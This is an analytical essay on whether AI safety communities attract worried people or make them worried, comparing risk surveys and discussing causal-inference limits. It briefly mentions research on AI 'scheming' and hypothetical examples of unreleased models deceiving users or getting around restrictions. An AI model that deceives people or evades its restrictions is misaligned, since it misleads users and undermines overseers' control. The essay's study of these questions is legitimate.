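# Do worried people join AI safety communities, or do the communities make them worried?

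## The question and the people it concerns

Fifty-nine attendees of a 2026 summit of AI safety leaders gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses power before 2100. In 2023, machine learning researchers answering a similar question about AI gave a median of 5%.

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Part of it deals with the worst case, in which systems more capable than people escape human control and humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control of its future. Many of the people who work on that case belong to a few overlapping circles in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford and London. They tend to think it far more likely than do most researchers in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data. The gap between the two groups can change. Portfolio's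 *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round of a survey of machine learning researchers, puts their median estimate at 10% in December 2024. The safety group's estimate is still two and a half times as high.

Worried people may have sought each other out, or people may have arrived with ordinary views and picked up the worry from those around them. Members may also have seen evidence that others lack. Which explanation is right affects how much weight to give the 25%, because a number that friends passed to one another deserves less trust than one that fifty-nine people reached separately.

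### What a risk estimate measures

An AI risk estimate, or p(doom), is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. It expresses a degree of belief, which nobody can check against a frequency, as an insurer checks the odds of a house fire, because the event has never happened. Two people who agree about the world can still give very different numbers because they have different questions in mind.

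They may have different outcomes in mind. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), people use "doom" for existential catastrophe, human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Extinction is the narrowest of these. Disempowerment can include a future in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, with no say over what happens. One summit attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that disempowerment need not make the future bad. Existential catastrophe is the broadest term, since philosophers use it for any permanent ruin of humanity's long-term prospects.

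Time limits vary too. Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on keeping its systems in line with human values, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Although lower, that figure may well be more alarming than 25% for extinction or disempowerment by 2100, since it covers a single outcome and about a seventh of the time. The summit organisers also did not mention AI in their question, so a respondent who feared a nuclear war could have included that in their estimate.

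Then there is the matter of what a person takes for granted. Some questions tell people to assume that advanced AI arrives. Let *A* stand for its arrival by 2100 and *D* for the catastrophe by 2100. If lesser systems cannot bring about *D*, then

P(*D*) = P(*A*) × P(*D* given *A*).

Someone who gives *A* a 50% chance, and *D* a 20% chance if *A* happens, has an unconditional estimate of 10% for *D*. A colleague who also gives *D* a 20% chance if *A* happens, but is certain that *A* will happen, has an estimate of 20%, even though the two disagree only about the timetable for AI.

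Real answers do not follow this logic closely. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gave random subsets of respondents different wordings of the question. The median was 5% when they asked about future AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with or without a limit of 100 years. It was 10% when they asked about the same outcome coming about through human inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could lead to that outcome, so its median should be no higher than the median for the outcome overall.

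In another question, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave an average of 9% to "extremely bad", for which the example was human extinction. That is lower than the averages on the three direct questions, which ranged from 14% to 19%, even though assuming HLMI should, if anything, have raised the estimate.

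So people seem to construct these numbers partly on the spot. Grace and colleagues count such framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They cite a more extreme case from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked. Those who saw example odds of other rare events gave much lower estimates.

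People's answers also depend on what they assume governments and companies will do about the danger, which they usually leave unstated. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed the audience at a Harvard event, adapted the 2023 question but added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". It lists that change among the likely reasons its respondents gave much higher answers than the machine learning researchers, along with the self-selected crowd, the multiple-choice format and two years of progress in AI. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* suggests that some forecasters are optimistic because they are counting on a future ban or tight regulation. Someone who takes the danger seriously can therefore give a low estimate because they expect politicians to act.

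Different wording probably explains some, but not most, of the gap between the summit and the researchers. The researchers' median varied by five points across the three direct questions, while the gap is twenty points, from 5% to 25%. However, Grace and colleagues did not test the summit's exact wording.

### The concerned network

The term "concerned network" covers the people in contact through research groups, offices, funders, courses and forums devoted to AI catastrophe. The network began largely with the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2000 he founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long based in Berkeley, and he later argued at length online that a machine able to improve itself could escape control. LessWrong is a forum of the "rationalists", who try to reason better and correct their own biases. It became a meeting place for people working on alignment,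 the problem of making AI act in accordance with human values, and some of them still publish there first.

Universities entered the field gradually. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the fullest recent account of the field, credits the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom with popularising, in a 2003 paper, the thought experiment of an AI that pursues making paperclips at everyone's expense. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the university closed it in April 2024. At Berkeley, the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in 2016.

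Most of the money comes from donors close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where effort does the most good and that took up AI risk early. Its best-known funder in this area is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Transformer, a publication that has run one of the sharper accounts of the network's insularity, counts more than $205 million from Coefficient Giving since January 2024 for groups working on "navigating transformative AI". Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder.

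A newcomer might start with ARENA, a training programme for alignment researchers, and then apply to MATS, which pairs people early in their careers with mentors. Applications to MATS have grown about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Donors aligned with effective altruism pay for much of this training. After MATS, she might go to METR, a non-profit that tests what the newest AI models can do. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder had worked at OpenAI, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement.

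She could work at Constellation in Berkeley or Trajan House in Oxford, two shared offices whose names insiders use as shorthand for a set of views. The Centre for Effective Altruism would invite her to its large EA Global conferences and, if she became senior enough, to the small summit for leaders. Recruitment now reaches well beyond engineers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Frame Fellowship gathering at a Berkeley event space popular with this community, where people who normally make videos about romance novels or climate change got advice on warning the public about rogue AI.

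Work and private life often overlap. Transformer, which places the field's main centres in London and the Bay Area, reports that researchers commonly have friends and partners in their own office or at one of the AI companies, and that some people in rationalist and effective altruist circles live with and date only each other. A small field whose members trust each other can move quickly, but that closeness would also let opinions spread unexamined.

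Members of the AI safety network distinguish several groups within it: the circle around MIRI, the campaigners for a pause in AI development, the academics, the staff of Anthropic, and the mainstream around the big funders. These groups disagree about, among other things, whether a safety-minded company should race its competitors. The network's boundary is also vague, so a professor who takes one grant and reads the forum counts as a member under only some definitions.

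### Four explanations for the gap

*Selection* means that people with high estimates of the risk are more likely to join, be invited or stay, so the group differs from outsiders without anyone changing their mind. For example, a student who already puts the risk at 30% applies for a fellowship in Berkeley, while her classmate who puts it at 1% never thinks of applying.

*Influence* means that belonging to the group changes a person's estimate of the risk from AI. *Influence by argument* comes from reasons and evidence the person meets there. For example, an engineer arrives at 3%, spends three months in a reading group looking for a flaw in the argument that we could lose control of AI, finds none, and leaves at 20%. *Influence by pressure* comes from status, friendship, income, deference or the wish to fit in. For example, a researcher who starts at 5% hears 30% every day at lunch from the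 people who will decide on his next grant, and within a year his old estimate has become awkward to say and then begun to seem odd to him. Deference counts as pressure because the person changes his estimate without any change in his own reasons. It can still be reasonable, as when patients defer to doctors.

*Shared evidence* means that members hold similar views because they learned the same facts, not because they copied one another. For example, two testers at different organisations who have never discussed their work might each watch an unreleased model get around its restrictions, and each raise her estimate of the risk. Shared evidence is hard to distinguish from influence by argument, since people often learn facts from colleagues. It counts as shared evidence if the fact would have changed the person's view without the colleague's interpretation.

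Several of these explanations can apply to the same person. A woman may apply because she is worried, hear a better argument in her first month, play down her doubts in front of new housemates and later read test results that outsiders have not seen. Selection also strengthens influence, because newcomers encounter more worry in a group that has attracted more worried people.

Sceptics are susceptible to all of this too. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that, until quite recently, most academics regarded alignment research as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, likened their suspicion to what one feels towards a person recruiting for a religion. A doctoral student in such a department who began to worry had a reason to keep quiet. Commercial pressure can also discourage people from voicing worries. A former OpenAI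 researcher said that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Some people may stay sceptical out of pride. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *the ai people have been right a lot* admits to not wanting the "ego hit" of having been wrong in a long-held scepticism.

### What critics and members claim

The critics mostly allege pressure. An article in Transformer describes a bubble in which "groupthink may be mistaken for truth", and a reader who agrees calls the result "an echo chamber where researchers speak primarily to each other" in a comment. The article also draws on a paper about "scheming", the possibility that AI systems secretly pursue aims of their own. The paper compares research on scheming with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, and warns that a small set of overlapping authors in a tight-knit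 community may over-interpret what they see. It also grants that most of these researchers act out of genuine concern, which fits selection just as well. The critics have described conditions in which pressure could easily operate, but to show that it did, they would need examples of people whose estimates changed because of it.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* contains a different complaint, that the extinction question is badly framed and that effective altruists' preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. These criticisms concern surveys and priorities, and accepting them doesn't require a view on how the network's members came to be worried.

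Members describe a different order, in which they were persuaded before they joined the community. Transformer reports that many of today's prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including a very long Harry Potter fan fiction, as "formative to their decision to join the field". Hubinger has said publicly, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" That statement is relevant to a separate suspicion, that talk of catastrophe is a sales pitch for powerful products, but he doesn't say in it how he came to believe this.

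Recollections of this kind are weak evidence, because a person who drifted into a view through friends would probably remember the arguments as well. It is also unclear when joining begins, since LessWrong is part of the network. Suppose someone reads it for three years at school, raises her estimate of the risk from AI from 2% to 30%, and then moves to Berkeley. She is a case of selection if joining means the move, but of influence by argument if it means the first page she read. Her baseline has to be the 2% she believed before first contact with the group, and hardly anyone writes such a number down at the time.

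## Checking where high estimates are concentrated

The concerned network has its main hubs in California and England, so its members' greater worry could reflect where they live rather than the group they belong to. Researchers in the Bay Area work close to the companies that build the most capable systems, and that alone could plausibly make them more worried than colleagues in Munich or Seoul. If so, other researchers in the same regions should be worried too, even if they have never met anyone from the network.

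### Country and employer

The best figures by country come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed machine learning researchers since 2016. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. They found working email addresses for 18,459 of them, offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and received 2,778 replies (15%). They put most questions to random subsets of respondents, so the regional results are based on only some of the replies.

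When asked directly about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, researchers with a first degree from Asia gave a median estimate of 10%, compared with 5% for those with first degrees from North America and Europe. Researchers from the regions that contain the network's hubs were therefore less worried, the opposite of what we would expect if country explained the high estimates.

Even this regional difference disappears on the question that told respondents to assume HLMI. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% for all three groups, those educated in Asia, in North America and elsewhere. Perhaps Asian-educated researchers agree with the others about how dangerous such machines would be but are more confident that they will arrive. The 2016 round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), received answers from 352 authors, 21%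 of those contacted. Respondents with first degrees from Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with first degrees from North America. For China and the United States alone, the figures were 28 and 76 years.

By 2023 the difference had shrunk, with Asian-educated researchers expecting HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else combined, though the earlier comparison left out Europe. Timing also doesn't fully explain the higher extinction estimates. Only one of the three versions of the extinction question had a time limit, and answers to the other two should depend on whether HLMI arrives, not when.

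"Region" in these surveys means where a person earned their first degree. The 2016 team used it as a stand-in for country of origin, and noted that many of their Asian respondents now studied or worked outside Asia. Someone who graduated in Beijing and has worked in Mountain View for ten years counts as Asian. So the figures are good evidence that a North American or European education is not associated with high estimates, but they can't show whether living in Berkeley today is.

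Much industrial AI research happens in and around the Bay Area, while universities are spread around the world. If worry were heavily concentrated in the Bay Area, industry researchers should therefore be more worried than academics, but both groups gave a median estimate of 5%. This is a weak check, because many industry researchers work in Beijing, London or Seattle.

High estimates are also spread across the profession rather than concentrated in one group. When asked about the effects of HLMI, 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, as did 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% of those with twenty or more years in their field. Grace and colleagues report no median above 10% for any region, sector or level of prior thought about the subject. The overall median for "extremely bad" was 5% in all three rounds of the survey, in 2016, 2022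 and 2023. Authors who answered a separate survey in 2019 gave a median of 2% for the same outcome.

### One question for insiders and outsiders

Comparing the network with other researchers would be much easier if both had answered the same question, and one earlier survey came close to this. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016), then both at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, sent a short online questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 to four groups with very different connections to the subject. They asked everyone to assume that HLMI will exist, which they defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a less strict definition than in the later surveys. Respondents then divided 100% among five outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

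| Group | Replies | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on artificial general intelligence, Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, Thessaloniki, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek association for AI | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 6% |

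The two worried groups were the ones whose members had attended conferences that the authors had organised or hosted. Not all of these people were members of the concerned network as it exists now. Many at the Oxford meeting wanted to build artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad human-like abilities, and had come to discuss how. But they were among the few researchers at the time who spent days together discussing what such machines might do to humanity.

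Müller and Bostrom describe the difference as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. The "theoretical" label fits the philosophers but not the Oxford attendees, since Müller and Bostrom report that the vast majority of them did technical work. The worried groups were also not simply the ones most excited about fast progress. The Thessaloniki conference had attracted many sceptics of grand claims for AI. Its attendees gave a median date of 2048 for an even chance of HLMI, close to the 2050 given by the most cited authors, but their estimated probability of catastrophe was more than twice as high.

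The Oxford attendees also gave a higher probability to an "extremely good" outcome, 28% on average compared with 20% among the most cited authors. They put 52% of their probability on the two extremes combined, while the most cited authors put 28% there. Their median estimate was a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans in most professions within thirty years of HLMI, compared with 50% for the most cited authors. So this group differed at least partly in believing that the stakes were very large in both directions.

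These samples are small, so a few extreme answers can shift their means. If one of the 26 Greek respondents had changed an answer from 0 to 100%, the group's mean would have risen by nearly four points, so we can't conclude anything from the difference between 6% and 8%. The difference between 8% and 24% is more robust, because at least five of the 29 most cited authors would have had to change their answers from 0 to 100% to close it.

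Country also does little to explain where high estimates are concentrated. Attendees at a conference in Thessaloniki gave an estimate three times that of the Greek professional body, but they came from many places, so the comparison is weak evidence about country. The most cited authors, many of them from the United States, gave one of the lower estimates of the groups surveyed.

The question is similar in form to the one about HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys, so the results can be compared over time. Machine learning researchers gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean probability of 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. Ten years after the Oxford conference, ordinary researchers' estimates were still well below those of its attendees, and the 2023 mean was almost the same as the 2013 estimate from the most cited authors.

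### Surveys of the network

The summit of AI safety leaders in 2026, whose median of 25% opened this inquiry, provides the most recent figures from inside the network. The organisers collected answers in February from attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have theirs made public. The mean was 34%, and the middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%. Nine people gave 70% or more, and the highest answer was 95%. (Some members of the network dispute how representative the guest list was.)

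The lowest answer in the published data was 5%, the same as the median machine learning researcher's answer in 2023. On the HLMI question, 42% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance.

The two groups overlap considerably at the upper end. Between 41% and 51% of the machine learning researchers gave 10% or more on the direct extinction questions, depending on the wording, and some gave very high numbers, which pull their mean up to between 14% and 19%. The summit attendees' median estimate is five times that of the researchers in 2023, but their mean is about twice as high. Because the groups overlap, a randomly chosen machine learning researcher may well be more worried than a randomly chosen summit attendee.

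In May 2021, an employee of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. They worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI or Open Philanthropy, or had recently left OpenAI. He first asked how likely it was that humanity doing too little technical safety research would make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. He then asked how likely it was that AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted would have the same result. Forty-four people answered. Their median was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about ten percentage points higher.

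Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%, so a single figure for "what the safety community thinks" would have described few of its members. The organiser had expected more agreement. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organisations would give more than 10% on a question much like his first one, but only 11 of the 19 respondents in that group (58%) did.

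A less well-known survey from August 2020 was sent to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, at some of the same organisations and several others, and 75 replied. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time, was 10%, and the mean was 23%. For the next fifty years, the median was 5% and the mean 12%. These people belonged to the network by almost any definition, yet their median of 10% is no higher than the one machine learning researchers gave in 2023 to the question about losing control of AI.

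Two surveys nine months apart produced very different estimates, and the reason is unclear. The 2020 question covered more ways for things to go wrong, including deliberate misuse of AI, so it should have produced the higher estimates. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in the 2021 survey, compared with 1 of 43 in 2020. But if we leave out MIRI staff and everyone who named no employer, the 2021 median on the second question is still 26%.

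The format may have mattered more. In 2020 respondents chose from a list that started at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. Seeing so many small numbers could easily lead someone to conclude that a sensible answer is a small one. In 2021 respondents typed in their own numbers, and many of them knew that the person who sent the survey was pessimistic. He acknowledged that this might have influenced them.

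The 2020 result is the best evidence that the gap is smaller than the summit figures suggest. It does not eliminate the gap, because the machine learning researchers also typed in their own numbers, and a list like the one from 2020 would presumably have lowered their answers too. Still, anyone who quotes 25% as the network's view should add that another sample of the same network gave 10% on a different form.

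### Differences between offices

The organiser of the 2021 survey published the individual answers without names, but included each respondent's employer if given. This allows a rough comparison of workplaces within the network. The figures below are for his second question, about AI systems failing to do what their deployers wanted.

| Organisation | Main base | Answers | Median | Lowest and highest |
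|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Berkeley | 5 | 70% | 66% and 98% |
| Open Philanthropy | San Francisco | 4 | 43% | 6% and 50% |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI or UC Berkeley | Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 15% and 63% |
| OpenAI | San Francisco | 6 | 26% | 2% and 30% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford | 10 | 15% | 10% and 56% |

The two groups that differ most, OpenAI and MIRI, work on opposite sides of San Francisco Bay. Every OpenAI respondent gave an estimate of 30% or lower, and every MIRI respondent gave 66% or higher. If the Bay Area itself made people worried, we would expect estimates from its offices to be more alike. The twelve Bay Area respondents outside MIRI have a median of 30%, which is 15 points above Oxford's, while the difference between MIRI and OpenAI is 44 points.

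With so few people in each row, one or two different respondents could change the order of the middle three organisations. Seventeen people also left the employer field blank, and we don't know who they were. The difference between MIRI and OpenAI would probably remain despite these problems, because the two sets of answers do not overlap. It suggests that even inside the network, a person's estimate is more closely related to their organisation than to their city. We can't tell from this difference whether MIRI made its staff so pessimistic or hired people who already were.

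### A small probability and a main worry

Ordinary researchers can take existential risk seriously without it being their main worry about AI. In a University College London survey of 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, only 3% named it as their main worry. But half of the machine learning researchers in the earlier AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or more, which would be alarming for almost any other technology.

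The two results are compatible because someone can assign a risk the same probability whether or not it ranks as their main worry. A homeowner who thinks there is a 5% chance that a flood will one day destroy her house may still worry most about the leaking roof, because it is certain to cost her money this winter. Similarly, a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as his main worry because he sees it every day. In principle, everyone could give an estimate of 5% without anyone naming extinction as their main worry.

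The AI Impacts data show this pattern within a single group of respondents. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. A catastrophe caused by a powerful system with the wrong goals attracted less extreme concern than either. Similarly, 54% said the problem of machines doing exactly what we ask instead of what we want was very important or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems.

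More than half of the researchers (55%) also said that concerns about future risks from AI stem "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. A good number evidently hold this view while also giving a 5% estimate.

So the University College London result is not an estimate of 3%, and it doesn't prove that the 5% median is inflated. It does show that the groups also differ in their main worry. People in the concerned network usually worry most about AI catastrophe, almost by definition, because they have organised their work around it. Comparing the networks by main worry would therefore produce a much bigger gap than comparing them by probability, but part of that gap would reflect what people do for a living.

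### How much wording and response bias could explain

The AI Impacts question with a limit of 100 years is the closest match to the summit question, but it covers only disempowerment that is "similarly permanent and severe", meaning comparable to extinction. The summit organisers asked about permanent disempowerment without requiring it to be severe. One attendee wondered how much control most of us have, even today, over how we spend our time, and a person who thinks of disempowerment in that way will find it much more likely than a catastrophe.

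Wording can have very large effects on this group's answers. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. A different subset answered a similar-sounding question, about when machines could take over every occupation rather than every task, and gave that a 50% chance by 2116. The way of asking mattered even when the event was the same. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Wording could therefore still have a large effect on estimates of catastrophe, even though the three versions that AI Impacts tried produced results within five points of each other.

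But wording cannot easily create a difference between groups that answered the same question. Müller and Bostrom gave insiders and outsiders the same form, with the same definition and the same five boxes, and the Oxford attendees still gave three times the estimate of the most cited authors. These old figures therefore deserve more attention than their small samples would otherwise justify.

The more common complaint about the AI Impacts surveys is response bias, the distortion caused when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. The response rate was 15%, and researchers who worry about AI may be more likely than others to respond. AI Impacts also has ties to the network that its surveys are often used to check. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research, and the invitations named some of the authors and their affiliations.

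Grace and colleagues tried to limit self-selection by paying respondents, sending at least four reminders and describing the subject only as the future of AI progress. They then looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the others, and women 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Most of these characteristics had no significant association with people's views on high-level machine intelligence, although women tended to expect less extreme outcomes. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so committed worriers are unlikely to have dominated the sample.

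None of this can detect a difference in opinion between people with similar careers. On the direct question without a time limit, 47% gave 10% or more. Suppose that people with such estimates were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. Their true share of the field would then be about 31%, because of every 100 researchers, those 31 would return roughly as many forms as 62 people responding at the same rate as the other 69. That would be a considerable error, but it would mean that machine learning researchers are less worried than they appear, and that the gap between them and the network is wider than the published figures show.

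Response bias could have exaggerated the gap only if worried researchers, or less worried members of the network, were less likely to respond. The second possibility is a real problem for the 2021 survey. If all 73 nonrespondents had answered 5%, the median for the whole group would have been 5% too. That assumption is extreme, but it can't be ruled out when only 38% responded.

Missing replies are less of a problem for the Oxford conference, since 65% of its attendees replied. Even if the other 39 had all put the chance of catastrophe at zero, the mean for the whole conference would have been about 16%, twice that of the most cited authors who replied. For the two groups to have the same mean, the 71 most cited authors who didn't reply would also have had to average 19%, more than double the mean of those who did, and neither condition seems likely.

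High estimates therefore follow the network far more clearly than country. Researchers educated in North America and Europe with no special tie to the network give answers around 5%, lower than colleagues educated in Asia. People who gather to discuss AI catastrophe tend to give higher answers, whether they meet in Oxford or Berkeley. The size of the gap is much less certain. It is fivefold on the medians of 2023 and 2026 and about twofold on the means, and the 2020 survey suggests it was once smaller still. Comparing members and non-members who live in the same city would be a sharper test of place, but none of these surveys makes that possible.

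## Why a gap between groups does not show its cause

People in the concerned network give higher estimates than other researchers, but we would see that pattern whether the network attracted worried people or made them worried. Better records might seem to be the answer. Imagine a complete list of who knows whom in AI safety, with everyone's risk estimate for each of the last ten years. Even that list might not settle the matter. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, prove that such data cannot separate selection from influence if some trait that nobody has measured affects both whom people associate with and what they believe. (Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties, and contagion is another word for influence.)

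### How friends come to agree without influence

Suppose that some people are more willing than others to accept a strange conclusion when every step towards it looks sound. These people enjoy each other's company, and they are also more likely to become worried about AI sooner or later. Ben and Maya are two such people, and they are friends. In 2024 Ben puts the risk from AI at 30% and Maya puts it at 5%. A year later Maya puts it at 25%, although she and Ben have never talked about AI.

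An observer who knew only about the friendship and the numbers would suspect that Ben had persuaded Maya. The actual causes run like this:

Ben's estimate in 2024 ← Ben's readiness → their friendship ← Maya's readiness → Maya's estimate in 2025

Ben's estimate doesn't affect Maya's, but it still helps us predict hers. If Ben gives a high number, he is probably someone who worries readily. Since Maya is his friend, she probably does too, so her estimate is likely to be high a year later. Over thousands of such pairs, people's estimates would appear to follow their friends' earlier ones even if nobody had persuaded anybody.

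Ben's readiness helps us predict his friend's because people become friends partly because they are alike. We could not use it to predict a random stranger's. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (Ogburn, 2017) describes the friendship as a "collider", a common effect of two causes. Analyzing only cases where the effect occurred makes the causes look related, and any study of friends, colleagues or summit guests includes only such cases.

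Collecting more data of the same kind would not help. Statisticians call a causal effect identifiable if processes that differ in that effect always produce different data. The effect of influence is not identifiable here, because the same data can arise with or without influence. Data on a million pairs of friends would show the pattern more precisely, but the pattern would still fit both explanations. Shalizi and Thomas add that the problem remains even if all the relationships between the variables are linear.

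### Why the usual corrections fall short

Comparing people who are alike in every way we can measure removes only the measured differences between them. In a 2009 study that Shalizi and Thomas discuss, Aral and colleagues tested whether users of an instant messaging service adopted a new online product because their contacts had. They used 46 characteristics to match users whose contacts had adopted the product with similar users whose contacts had not. Any other characteristic that affected both friendship and adoption would still count as influence. A study of AI researchers could likewise match people on age, degree, employer and citations but miss their readiness to accept strange conclusions.

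Measured traits would be enough to tell the two explanations apart if they captured everything about the hidden trait that affects beliefs, or everything about it that affects who meets whom. Few people could list all the reasons for a friendship, but a researcher with a fellowship's application forms and reviewers' scores could know nearly everything that went into its admission decisions. The researcher still couldn't tell from these records why some people applied and others never thought of it.

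Another correction accounts for what both people believed earlier. Ogburn uses two imaginary students, Pat and Lee, to show how this can go wrong. They become friends because injuries have stopped them both from running. Pat soon gains weight, and Lee does so months later. Comparing students who weighed the same in September would not solve the problem, because the injuries affect how their weight will change over the year. Maya is in a similar position in 2024. Her 5% is the same as the typical researcher's, but she is more likely to raise it. Friendships between people who think alike may also last longer, and accounting for their earlier views does not fully correct for this.

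A cleverer method uses friendships that only one person acknowledges. Christakis and Fowler used it in a well-known 2007 study of whether obesity spreads between friends. If Maya names Ben as a friend but he doesn't name her, whatever they have in common should matter equally in both directions. So if Ben's past predicts Maya's present better than her past predicts his present, the difference should be due to Ben's influence on Maya.

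Shalizi and Thomas tested this reasoning by simulating networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. Each person had a hidden trait. People with similar traits were more likely to know each other, and they preferred to name friends whose trait was near the middle of the range. The method should have favoured each direction about half the time, but in roughly 77% of 5,000 runs, the named friend appeared to have more influence than the person who named them.

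Many ties in AI safety are one-sided, such as those between Yudkowsky and readers he has never heard of. If these readers' estimates move towards his over the years, his writing may not be the cause, because people who chose to read him over other authors may have been moving in that direction anyway.

Influence can also look like temperament. In another simulation, Shalizi and Thomas divided people into two types who mostly knew others of their own type. Each person started with a choice made by coin toss, then people repeatedly copied a random neighbour. Type had no effect on the choice, but after a few hundred steps it predicted the choice, because people mostly copied others of their own type. The association even changed direction within a single run.

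If a survey found that mathematicians in the concerned network were more worried than biologists, that would not show that mathematical minds are drawn to worry. The mathematicians may spend time mostly with each other and become more worried as a result.

### Shared surroundings

People can also become alike because the same things happen to them. In Ogburn's example, two students move to the same neighbourhood, where fast food restaurants then replace the grocery store and the gym. Both gain weight, one within weeks and the other only when winter and exams arrive. Someone looking at when each gained weight might think the second had copied the first.

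Something similar could easily happen at an AI company. Two engineers see the same unreleased model deceive its users in March. One raises her estimate of the risk that week. The other, busy with a deadline, thinks it through in June and raises his. Her worry would seem to have spread to him, although both were responding to the same evidence. But the engineers also live in the same city, read the same newspaper and work for the same company, whose stock may make them rich. Any of these could change both their estimates without being evidence about the danger.

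Comparing people only with others in the same community would remove the effect of shared surroundings if we knew where each community began and ended. This is hard because the network of people worried about AI has a vague boundary. A single event can also involve both selection and shared surroundings, as when two people become friends because they work in the same lab.

### The same gap explained in two ways

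A hypothetical example shows how similar the effects of selection and influence can look. Neither version describes what happened at the summit.

It starts from the machine learning researchers who answered the 2023 survey, with their median of 5% and mean of 16.2%. A lognormal curve has roughly the right shape, with mostly low values and a few very high ones. The logarithms of the answers follow the familiar bell curve, and σ measures how widely those logarithms spread. The mean and median are related by

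mean = median × e^(σ²/2).

Here e^(σ²/2) has to be 16.2 ÷ 5 = 3.24, which makes σ about 1.53.

Now suppose that the gap comes entirely from selection, and nobody changes their mind. The summit's organisers pick guests at random from the researchers whose estimates exceed some threshold. For the guests' median to be 25%, half of the researchers above the threshold must also be above 25%. On the curve, 14.7% of researchers are above 25%, so 29.4% must be above the threshold, which puts it at about 11.5%. The middle half of the guests would then give estimates from 16% to 46%.

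Suppose instead that the group's influence causes the whole gap. The organisers pick researchers at random, and joining multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. Raising a 5% chance (odds of 1 to 19) to 25% (odds of 1 to 3) takes a multiplier of 19 ÷ 3, or about 6.33. On the curve, the middle half of researchers start between 1.8% and 14%, and joining moves them to between 10% and 51%.

| | Lower end of middle half | Median | Upper end of middle half | Mean |
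|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 16% | 25% | 46% | 36% |
| Influence alone | 10% | 25% | 51% | 33% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 14% | 25% | 50% | 34% |

The summit's real figures all fall between those for selection alone and those for influence alone, but with only 59 respondents, this doesn't show that the truth is a mixture of the two. Chance could easily put the lower end of the middle half anywhere from about 14% to 19% under selection alone and from about 6% to 16% under influence alone, so the summit's 14% is compatible with both.

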